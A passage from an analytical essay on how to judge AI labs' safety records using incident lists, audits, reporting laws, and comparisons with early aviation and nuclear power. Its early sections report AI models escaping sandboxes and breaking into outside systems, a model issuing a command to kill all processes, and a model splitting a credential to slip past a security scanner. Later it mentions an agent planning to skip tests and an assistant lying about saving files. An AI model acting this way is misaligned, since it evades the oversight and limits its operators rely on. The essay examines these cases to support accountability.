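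Outcome bias affects judgements of labs in both directions. The GitHub escape did far less harm than the Hugging Face breach, but in both cases OpenAI had relied on a barrier that its models could get through. Someone who judges by results will be too lenient about the GitHub escape. In blaming the company for the Hugging Face breach, they may also wrongly assume either that nobody could have foreseen anything like it or that it was certain to happen.

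OpenAI partly learned from the GitHub escape. It added close monitoring when it gave its staff access to that model again, but it conceded in its August post that its monitoring still did not cover all training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. The Hugging Face breach began in one of the company's tests.

### Stopped by a safeguard or by luck

A near miss is reassuring only if whatever stopped it would probably work again. OpenAI's report on the long-running model describes one that was stopped by luck. After some of the model's commands got stuck, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI rated the incident low severity, which may be right, but a time limit on a struggling computer can't be relied on to stop reckless commands.

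In another case, a security scanner blocked a model's first attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, because the attempt contained a login credential. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later, so that the whole credential never appeared in what the scanner checked. A record of the first attempt alone would have made the scanner look more reliable than it was.

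To tell whether safeguards or luck prevented a failure, an investigator needs logs that show which barrier acted, when it acted and whether anyone had designed it for that purpose. It also helps to know how many other barriers remained. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found that models had used several faults in their sandboxes without compromising any outside system. That outcome is evidence of sound design if a second barrier stood behind each fault, but not if the models merely had no reason to go further.

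Repeating the event can also help show whether a safeguard or luck prevented the failure. A real safeguard should still work when an irrelevant detail changes, such as how busy the computer is, while a lucky outcome usually won't recur. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what it missed was minor. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI had built the monitoring in response to failures like these, so it may do worse with new ones.

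It also matters who noticed the problem. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic found the first three of the four break-ins it disclosed that summer, none of which had been stopped by an alarm. If the damage was small, that was because of what the models happened to do, and Anthropic might not have known of these cases without OpenAI's disclosure.

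Anthropic's review also shows how easily a smaller review could miss incidents. It found three in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, someone who examined 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have a 98 percent chance of finding none.

### What a clean record proves

Defenders of the labs can point out that no AI release has yet caused a catastrophe. Statisticians can measure how much that proves with the "rule of three". If each release independently has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of n releases without one is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5 percent when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained the rule to doctors.

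After 50 releases without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 3/50, or 6 percent per release. A lab with that level of risk would still get through 50 releases without a catastrophe about one time in twenty. The bound is roughly the highest risk that is still plausible given the clean record, and the actual risk could be far lower or even zero.

The chance of 50 clean releases is 95 percent if the risk is 0.1 percent per release, and 36 percent if it is 2 percent. The clean record therefore favours the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 to 1, so it should reassure people a little. To lower the upper bound to the bridge engineers' 1 in 100,000 from the record alone, the labs would need 300,000 releases without a catastrophe.

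Even these modest conclusions assume that later releases resemble earlier ones. An early chatbot could not have carried out an expert-level cyberattack however careless its makers were, so its harmless release is no evidence about the danger of a model that can. If 45 of the 50 releases were too weak to cause a catastrophe, only five count. The exact upper bound is then about 45 percent per release. (The rule of three itself is inaccurate for so few trials.)

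Soares and Yudkowsky would go further and say that none of the 50 count, since their prediction concerns much stronger systems. If Barnett and colleagues are right about gradual fixes, later releases could be safer than earlier ones, and the old bound would be too pessimistic. Counting harmless releases can't settle this dispute. Studying lesser failures may help more. Nuclear engineers do this in precursor analysis to estimate the risk of accidents too rare to count.

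### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some researchers think that a clean record proves even less when the catastrophe in question is extinction, because nobody could be around to observe a record that contained one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to the existence of observers" and has nothing to do with the company.)

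Suppose a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some period, and observers survive it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, that share is 9 percent. Survivors who estimated the risk directly from their history would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. As Q approaches zero, the share of surviving histories that include the catastrophe also approaches zero.

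The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that survival is itself evidence about the level of risk. If the chance of extinction were 50 percent a year, humanity would have less than one chance in a thousand of lasting ten years, so anyone alive after ten years has good reason to think the risk was lower. John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad. Only a survivor could wonder why every marksman missed, but the prisoner should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

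Survival does seem to be evidence, as the objection holds, but the rule of three still limits how much we can infer from a short record. The dispute also matters little for most judgements of the labs, since it concerns only disasters that would kill nearly everyone. If an AI system caused an accident that killed ten thousand people, many others would still be alive to report it.

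## Audits and reporting rules that cover every lab

The remedy for a selective list of failures is to ask every lab the same questions and record the good answers along with the bad. Outsiders then know how many chances each lab had to fail, and the comparison includes labs too dull or secretive to get press coverage. American drug regulators did something similar when they reviewed thousands of medicines already on sale.

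In 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary safety promises from AI companies, and 16 companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. The researchers looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them marked all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

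OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30. Anthropic had 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. The average was 16, and Apple came last with 4. A critic could write a true and damaging list of the five questions OpenAI failed, including whether it "empowers" its safety teams. Readers of that list would not learn that the other 15 companies had done worse, or that only Google and the start-up Inflection had passed the question about safety teams.

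Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-made images and audio, but half of them passed automatically because they don't make models that produce either.

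### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on a broader set of questions about twice a year. Its staff gather company documents, news reports and answers to a questionnaire, and send them to a panel of seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per area and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each area, then averages the six area grades with equal weight.

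| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
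| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Because the categories are weighted equally, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information counts as much towards its overall grade as its D+ for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Someone who shares Soares and Yudkowsky's fears should mostly ignore the overall grade and look at existential safety, which six of the nine companies failed.

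Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score fell by only 0.03 points, from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28. xAI's score fell much more, from 1.17 to 0.65.

Comparing every lab on the same question can change what a familiar episode shows. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause development drew much attention, but the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped theirs. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals. It better supports the view that competition weakens such promises across the industry.

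The panel also found omissions that would never make the news because no incident followed. None of the nine companies had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only one to explain how outside testing fitted in with its own staff's use of a model. It disclosed that the outside testers had finished only after a period of "broad internal use", which exposed it to criticism that the other companies avoided by disclosing less.

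### Written policies and openness

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, focuses on the policies in which companies explain how they will prevent catastrophes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies for SaferAI against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria are weighted differently, but they fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

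Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 percent, though SaferAI had helped to write its policy. Meta scored 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and Nvidia 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51 percent, so most of them could improve a lot by adopting existing practices. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before it withdrew its promise to pause. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

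AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, was largely one person's work. Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies, weighting each criterion by how much it mattered for safety and how informative it was, and described the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". The results varied widely by subject. Google DeepMind led on planning for dangerous AI with 26 percent, while OpenAI scored zero. But OpenAI scored 32 percent on sharing information about risks, and Google DeepMind scored 13. No company scored above 8 percent for preparing to deal with AI that schemes against its makers. Stein-Perlman stopped updating the site in September 2025.

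The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 kinds of information, from the energy used in training to protections for whistleblowers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was in the top group with the business-software companies Writer and AI21 Labs. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. The bottom group was Mistral, xAI and the image company Midjourney, and the last two scored 14 each.

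The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Stricter marking probably explains part of the fall, since the researchers replaced many of the questions and tightened the criteria for several others. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reports its training energy and carbon emissions. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6 and Anthropic 5. All four faced the same new questions, so stricter marking is unlikely to explain all of the difference between their losses.

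Openness is also a poor proxy for care. IBM scored 95 for openness but satisfied only 16 of the 30 White House questions, and it doesn't compete to build the most capable models.

### Where the rankings agree

Three of the audits give overall scores for most of the best-known labs:

| Lab | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Wang and colleagues, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
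| Anthropic | 2.66 out of 4.3 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three, and xAI comes last of these labs wherever it appears. The transparency index ranking is partly similar, with Anthropic and Google above OpenAI, OpenAI above Meta, and xAI again last of the five. But the gaps at the top are often tiny. OpenAI and Anthropic differ by one question on the White House promises and by one percentage point on written policies.

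The audits differ most on Meta. SaferAI put it just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues say they marked only the wording of each policy. Meta's policy describes how specific disasters could unfold, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also gave credit for other things, such as safety research.

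The five audits agree, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its questions about safety policies, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the transparency index and the White House study. All five audits also rely heavily on the same company documents, so one misleading document could distort several rankings. xAI's low position is probably the most reliable finding, because it holds for policies, openness and the broader grades.

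### Paper and conduct

Auditors can read a lab's policies much more easily than they can watch its staff at work. The Future of Life Institute admits it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice and can't check companies' claims independently. Staying silent therefore tends to hurt a lab in an audit, even though it helps the lab look better in the news. xAI's score fell by almost half in the same edition in which it first failed to return the institute's questionnaire. Silence may explain some of that fall, but the reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

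An audit of written policies gives a lab credit for a promise whether or not the lab keeps it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although it had committed in its policy to sharing results. They also warn that public scoring might encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputations.

Two of the audits differ widely on Meta's record with children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for child protection because it worked with two organisations in that field, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. Both judgements can be right, because a company can take a useful step and still do a great deal of harm.

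The institute does consider real incidents, but it can grade only those it knows about, so this part of the index has the same biases as news coverage. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the public knew that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' systems. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C for current harms without knowing that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

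The choice of questions reflects what the auditors value. The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A lab could handle its models carefully and still oppose the ban. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the reviewers agreed on a C or whether it was the average of an A and an F.

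A low score doesn't show how the labs compare with other industries either. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria "aspirational" and say that low marks may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power, but they did not score an airline or a reactor operator on the same 65 criteria. Anthropic's 34 percent would be alarming if a typical reactor operator scored 90, but it would not be far behind if the operator scored 45. The audits are therefore more useful for comparing labs than for deciding whether any of them is adequate.

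### What labs must tell governments

Governments could get a better count of actual failures by requiring every lab to report them. As of May 2026, the European Union, California and New York were the only places with laws that required reports of AI incidents specifically, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in 2027. These are the main duties for companies that develop the most capable models:

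| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | An anonymous yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
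| New York's RAISE Act | The state government | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

The European deadlines come from the code, which companies can choose to sign as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Companies that make or use those systems report to national authorities, and nobody is responsible for combining their reports with those sent to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues add that the European definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

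The two American laws are narrower. They apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The incident in which the coding assistant lied to a programmer about saving files would probably not count under any of these rules.

Reporting deadlines don't solve the problem of detection, because they start only when a company learns of an incident. A count of legally required reports could therefore still favour a lab that never searches its logs, just as the public list does.

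Outsiders can't yet use these reports to compare labs. California's summaries won't let them do so either, because the summaries will be anonymous. Nor will the summaries give a failure rate unless the companies report their exposure.

A yearly total would still help test how complete the public list is. Suppose California counted 60 incidents in a year and the public had heard of only 20. At most a third of such incidents would have become public, and the true share would be lower if the labs had missed or hidden others. This would give outsiders an upper limit on the inclusion probability, which they otherwise have to guess. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure page gives more detail than an anonymous total would, but it covers only one lab.

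A useful report must also explain what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep records of an agent's actions, its written reasoning and the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Public databases rarely contain such records, partly because the records can include users' private information.

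SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety policy. Stelling and colleagues expect this to help keep developers' practices in line with their promises, though they say the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could also encourage companies to write vague policies, since violations of those are harder to prove.

### Evaluators inside the labs

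People who work inside a lab can see decisions that never appear in a policy or an incident report. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

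OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

If these evaluators examined a random sample of a lab's safety decisions, they could count the good ones as well as the bad and estimate a failure rate without relying on leaks or press releases. That would fill the largest gap in the public record. Because METR works at both labs, it could ask the same questions at each. But neither announcement promises such a sample, and an agreed scope can leave out important failures, as it did with the wiki posts in METR's earlier review at OpenAI.

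The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority, since a bank examiner works for a regulator and has legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Outsiders will find redactions hard to judge, because a blacked-out passage could hide a trade secret or an embarrassing mistake. Evaluators could reduce that doubt by stating how much the lab removed and whether the missing material would have changed their conclusions.

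## Aviation's early safety record

The auditors who score AI labs borrow some of their criteria from aviation, which would have scored badly in its first few decades. The US Post Office began carrying mail by plane in 1918. Its pilots sat in open cockpits and at first had no instruments or radios. According to USPS's *Airmail History in Pictures, 1918–1928*, 34 of the roughly 200 people who flew for the service between August 1918 and September 1927, about one in six, died in crashes.

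Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* lists all 43 people the air mail service lost, including mechanics and other staff. Fifteen of them died in 1920. Pilots flew into trees, a factory smokestack and cables across a river, often in fog. Accidents involving three JL aircraft killed seven people in little more than five months, and the Post Office got rid of the type.

The air mail service had about as many deaths in 1919 (five) as in 1923 (six), but it was flying much further by 1923. In 1919 it lost one person for roughly every 115,000 miles flown, according to Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail*. By the mid-1920s it could fly about 2.5 million miles in a year with one fatal accident, as *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* records. Better ground equipment helped. When private companies took over the mail, the Post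 Office gave the government's new aviation regulator 405 beacons and 89 emergency landing fields, according to the Post Office's history *Airmail*.

The first passenger airlines were safer than the early mail planes but very dangerous by today's standards. Official figures for the second half of 1929, reported in *Time*, implied about one fatal accident per 1.06 million miles on scheduled American airlines. At that rate, someone who flew 10,000 miles a year might die in the 106th year. On other civil flights, such as sightseeing trips, the same person might die in the 37th year. A stockbrokers' review quoted in *Aeroplane Flying* counted 18 deaths among the 173,405 passengers on scheduled lines in 1929, or about one in 9,600.

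### The long fall

The improvement after 1929 was uneven. American airlines did much worse in 1936 and 1937 than in 1933, according to Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940), but in 1939 only nine passengers died in about 733 million passenger miles, or 1.2 per 100 million. By 1958 the fatality rate on scheduled flights had fallen to 0.38. It then jumped to 0.73 in 1959, the year jets spread through the American airlines. None of that year's deaths on scheduled flights happened on a pure jet, according to Time (1960), though a reader might well have blamed the new technology for the increase.

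The best long series comes from Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor (and not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize), and Jan Reig Torra. They count passenger deaths per boarding, which answers the question a person with a ticket would ask. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their worldwide figures, shown here below the American one for 1929:

| Period | One passenger death per |
|---|---|
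| 1929 (US scheduled airlines only) | 9,600 passengers |
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 between the first and last worldwide periods, or about 7 percent a year. It has fallen about 1,400-fold since 1929, though the 1929 figure is for one country rather than the world. The series includes deliberate attacks but leaves out deaths from Covid-19 caught on planes, which Barnett and Reig Torra estimate at about 4,760 by the end of 2022.

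IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. There were slightly fewer accidents than in 2024, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394 because two crashes accounted for 77 percent of the 2025 deaths. One year's figures are therefore weak evidence of the trend. Over five years, the rate was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade earlier.

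These rates are more trustworthy than anything available for AI labs. Airlines log every flight, so the exposure is known, and they can hardly hide the loss of an airliner, so the inclusion probability for a fatal crash is close to 100 percent. Minor accidents are harder to count consistently. IATA counts any accident that does more than $1 million of damage, and it hasn't adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005, so less severe accidents now qualify.

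### The fight over publishing causes

Barnett attributes the fall to better technology, extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. In the United States, that work began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required the Department of Commerce to regulate flying and to "make public the causes of accidents". The department published detailed findings at first. After pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested, it switched to half-yearly statistics that did not identify individual crashes (Johnson 2000, *The "Rock"*).

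Senator Sam Bratton of New Mexico challenged this secrecy after an airliner crashed in his state in September 1929. The department's defence was weak in places. It admitted giving airlines the findings that it withheld from the families of the dead. In January 1930 airline staff destroyed the wreckage of a crashed plane with a federal inspector's permission. The inspector explained, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public."

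But officials also made a serious argument that witnesses would say less if their words could be used in a lawsuit. Senator Hiram Bingham described a crash that had baffled investigators until a friend of the dead pilot confided that the two had been drinking before the flight. The friend might have kept quiet if investigators had been required to make everything public.

Public pressure settled the matter in March 1931, when a crash in Kansas killed Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in America. Within three days the department blamed a broken propeller. Five days later it blamed ice instead, because searchers had found the propeller buried under the wreck. In 1934 Congress let investigators summon witnesses and publish their findings, but barred the use of those findings as evidence in claims for damages. This restriction answered much of the officials' argument for keeping causes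 secret.

The investigators still worked for the government department that promoted and regulated aviation, so they might have to criticise their own colleagues. The United States set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975. Investigation remains patchy elsewhere. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 percent of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and only 19 percent in Africa.

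### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service with the airline BOAC in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up shortly after leaving Rome and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights the next day.

Most of the wreckage was under water, so engineers drew up a list of possible causes and modified the aircraft to guard against them. They thought fire was the most likely cause. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March, although nobody yet knew why the first one had broken up. On 8 April another broke up on its way from Rome to Cairo, killing 21 people. BOAC grounded its fleet again, and this time the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

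Scientists at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water. They repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and let it out, which imitated in minutes the stretching caused by pressurising a cabin for a flight. They used water because compressed air would have blown the cabin apart and destroyed the evidence. This Comet had already made about 1,200 real flights, and after roughly 1,800 simulated ones the cabin tore open from a crack near the corner of an opening in its side. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads gradually crack metal that could easily withstand any one of them. Wreckage that the Royal Navy had raised from the seabed also showed fatigue.

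De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the crashes, and its test section had survived more than 15,000 cycles of pressure. But its engineers had earlier subjected the same section to about twice the normal pressure, which happened to make the metal around the corners more resistant to fatigue. The result, though accurate for that section, greatly overstated how long the aircraft in service would last.

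De Havilland redesigned the cabin, and a new Comet crossed the Atlantic with passengers in 1958. Rival manufacturers also learned from the published findings. The second crash might not have happened if the Comets had stayed on the ground until the tank test. Aviation could recover from such a mistake, but it is far less certain that AI developers could.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

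On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had told the crew they were "cleared for the approach", which they took to mean they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA. The United crew reported the incident through their company's new anonymous reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* quotes NASA's explanation that no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

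TWA and the US Air Force had both told the regulator, the FAA, that pilots could misinterpret the phrase, according to the NTSB report quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*. The United crew's near miss was a stronger warning of the same problem, but only United's pilots heard about it.

The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send in accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts can call them for more detail, and they remove identifying information before adding each account to a database.

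The FAA also normally waives the fine or suspension for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, provided it hasn't found another violation by that person in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. It gives people a reason to report errors that might otherwise have stayed secret. NASA turns urgent reports into alerts, on subjects as specific as confusing taxiway signs at one airport in Louisiana.

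Like the FAA, NASA warns against using these voluntary reports to measure how common a problem is. NASA doesn't independently check each report, and the immunity distorts the sample, because a pilot who thinks radar recorded a mistake has a stronger reason to report it than one who thinks nobody noticed. An alert about a runway can also prompt more reports about it, even if the runway is no more dangerous than before.

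### Boeing and the average

By the late 2010s, flying was so safe that a passenger might reasonably have trusted any new airliner from a leading manufacturer. Then a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated it was too high.

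The 737 MAX had made fewer than a million flights by its second fatal crash. At the industry's average for 2012 to 2016, one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights, even a million flights would have produced about 0.29 fatal accidents, and the chance of two or more would have been about 3 percent. The crashes' shared cause was much stronger evidence of a problem with the aircraft than their number. Airlines fly dozens of aircraft types, and people naturally look hardest at the one that has just crashed twice, so the number alone could still have been bad luck. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that without a fix the type might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide only after the second crash.

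A good average can also hide large differences between airlines and countries. IATA's members had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, while other airlines had 3.09. In 2018–2022, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in the group of countries with the worst records as in the group with the best. According to Time's *Dangerous Gypsies*, established American companies and freelance "gypsy" pilots each operated about 600 planes in total in 1922, but the companies had 12 accidents and the freelancers 122.

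### A critic in 1930

A critic in 1930 who had only a list of crashes would have been right to call flying dangerous. At the 1929 rate, someone who took a scheduled flight every week had about a 1 in 185 chance of dying within a year. The critic would also have been right to suspect that the industry and its regulator were hiding the causes of accidents. Anyone who read the details of the crashes could have identified fog, fire and forced landings as problems to solve.

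The list would have been a poor guide to airline safety. *Aerial Accidents* (1931) reports that 608 people died in American civil flying in 1930, only 32 of them on regular lines. The rest died in what officials called "miscellaneous" operations. A critic who blamed the airlines for all 608 deaths would have overstated their death toll by a factor of 19.

It would also have been a poor guide to the trend. Recorded aeroplane deaths rose from 214 in 1927 to 473 in 1928, according to *Safer Than Motoring*, but flying was also growing quickly. The American airmail network grew from 8,223 miles of routes at the end of 1927 to 24,088 by July 1929, according to *Aviation* (1929). Erhard Milch, a director of the German airline Luft Hansa, complained in *Regularity in Transport Aviation* (1929) that critics left the increase in flying "completely out of account". Milch had an interest in saying so,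 but British figures support his point. In 1919–1924, British aircraft flew about 357,000 miles for each accident that killed or injured someone on board. In 1925–1929 they flew 1,279,000 miles for each one, according to *One Accident*.

People who defended flying made mistakes with denominators too. The stockbrokers' review implied that flying was twice as safe as driving by comparing 10.38 airline deaths per 100,000 passengers with 20.9 for cars. The car figure was almost certainly annual deaths per 100,000 people, while the airline figure was closer to the risk of a single trip. Someone who flew ten times a year would have faced about five times the yearly risk from cars. On 1 March 1931, thirty days before Rockne's plane crashed, the magazine Aviation told airlines that their 1930 record had removed the last reason to be apologetic about safety (Aviation Week, 1931).

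The critic's worst mistake would have been to conclude that flying could never become safe. No one could have predicted the 1,400-fold improvement from a list of crashes or from the airlines' good year. Much of that improvement depended on people who refused to accept individual crashes as a necessary consequence of flying.

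## Nuclear power's early safety record

Early aircraft crashed often enough that people could measure the industry's progress by its crash rate, provided they used the right denominator. Serious nuclear accidents are much rarer, so engineers had to estimate the risk before they had many accidents to learn from.

The best-known accidents of the first few decades happened at very different kinds of site:

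| Year | Site | Purpose | What went wrong | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | NRX, Canada | Research | Faulty control rods and operators' mistakes let the power surge | Ruined core, basement full of radioactive water, no known deaths |
| 1955 | EBR-I, Idaho | Experiment | Operators lost control of the power during a test | Partly melted core, no injuries |
| 1957 | Kyshtym, Soviet Union | Plutonium for bombs | A tank of radioactive waste overheated and exploded | More than 10,000 people lost their homes; death toll unknown |
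| 1957 | Windscale, England | Plutonium for bombs | The reactor caught fire | Radioactive fallout on farmland; a disputed estimate of about 100 deaths |
| 1961 | SL-1, Idaho | US Army prototype | Someone pulled a control rod out too far by hand | Three deaths |
| 1966 | Fermi 1, Michigan | Demonstration reactor | A loose piece of metal blocked the coolant | Some melted fuel, no injuries |
| 1979 | Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | Power station | A valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling | About half the core melted; health effects too small to measure |
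| 1986 | Chernobyl, Soviet Ukraine | Power station | Operators ran a risky test on a reactor with an unstable design | About 31 early deaths, and perhaps 4,000 to 16,000 later ones |

Of the eight accidents, only Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened at ordinary power stations, so those are the two to count when judging how safe nuclear electricity was. There is good reason to count all eight when judging how well engineers controlled a new technology, but the total operating time must then include every research and military reactor, and armed forces don't publish all of those figures.

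The industry learned from its experiments. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, trace a basic design rule to the EBR-I accident: when a reactor's power rises, the physics of the core should push it back down. The Windscale accident encouraged designers to put several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. But three decades after the EBR-I accident, Chernobyl's reactor broke the EBR-I rule at low power.

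### What people knew at the time

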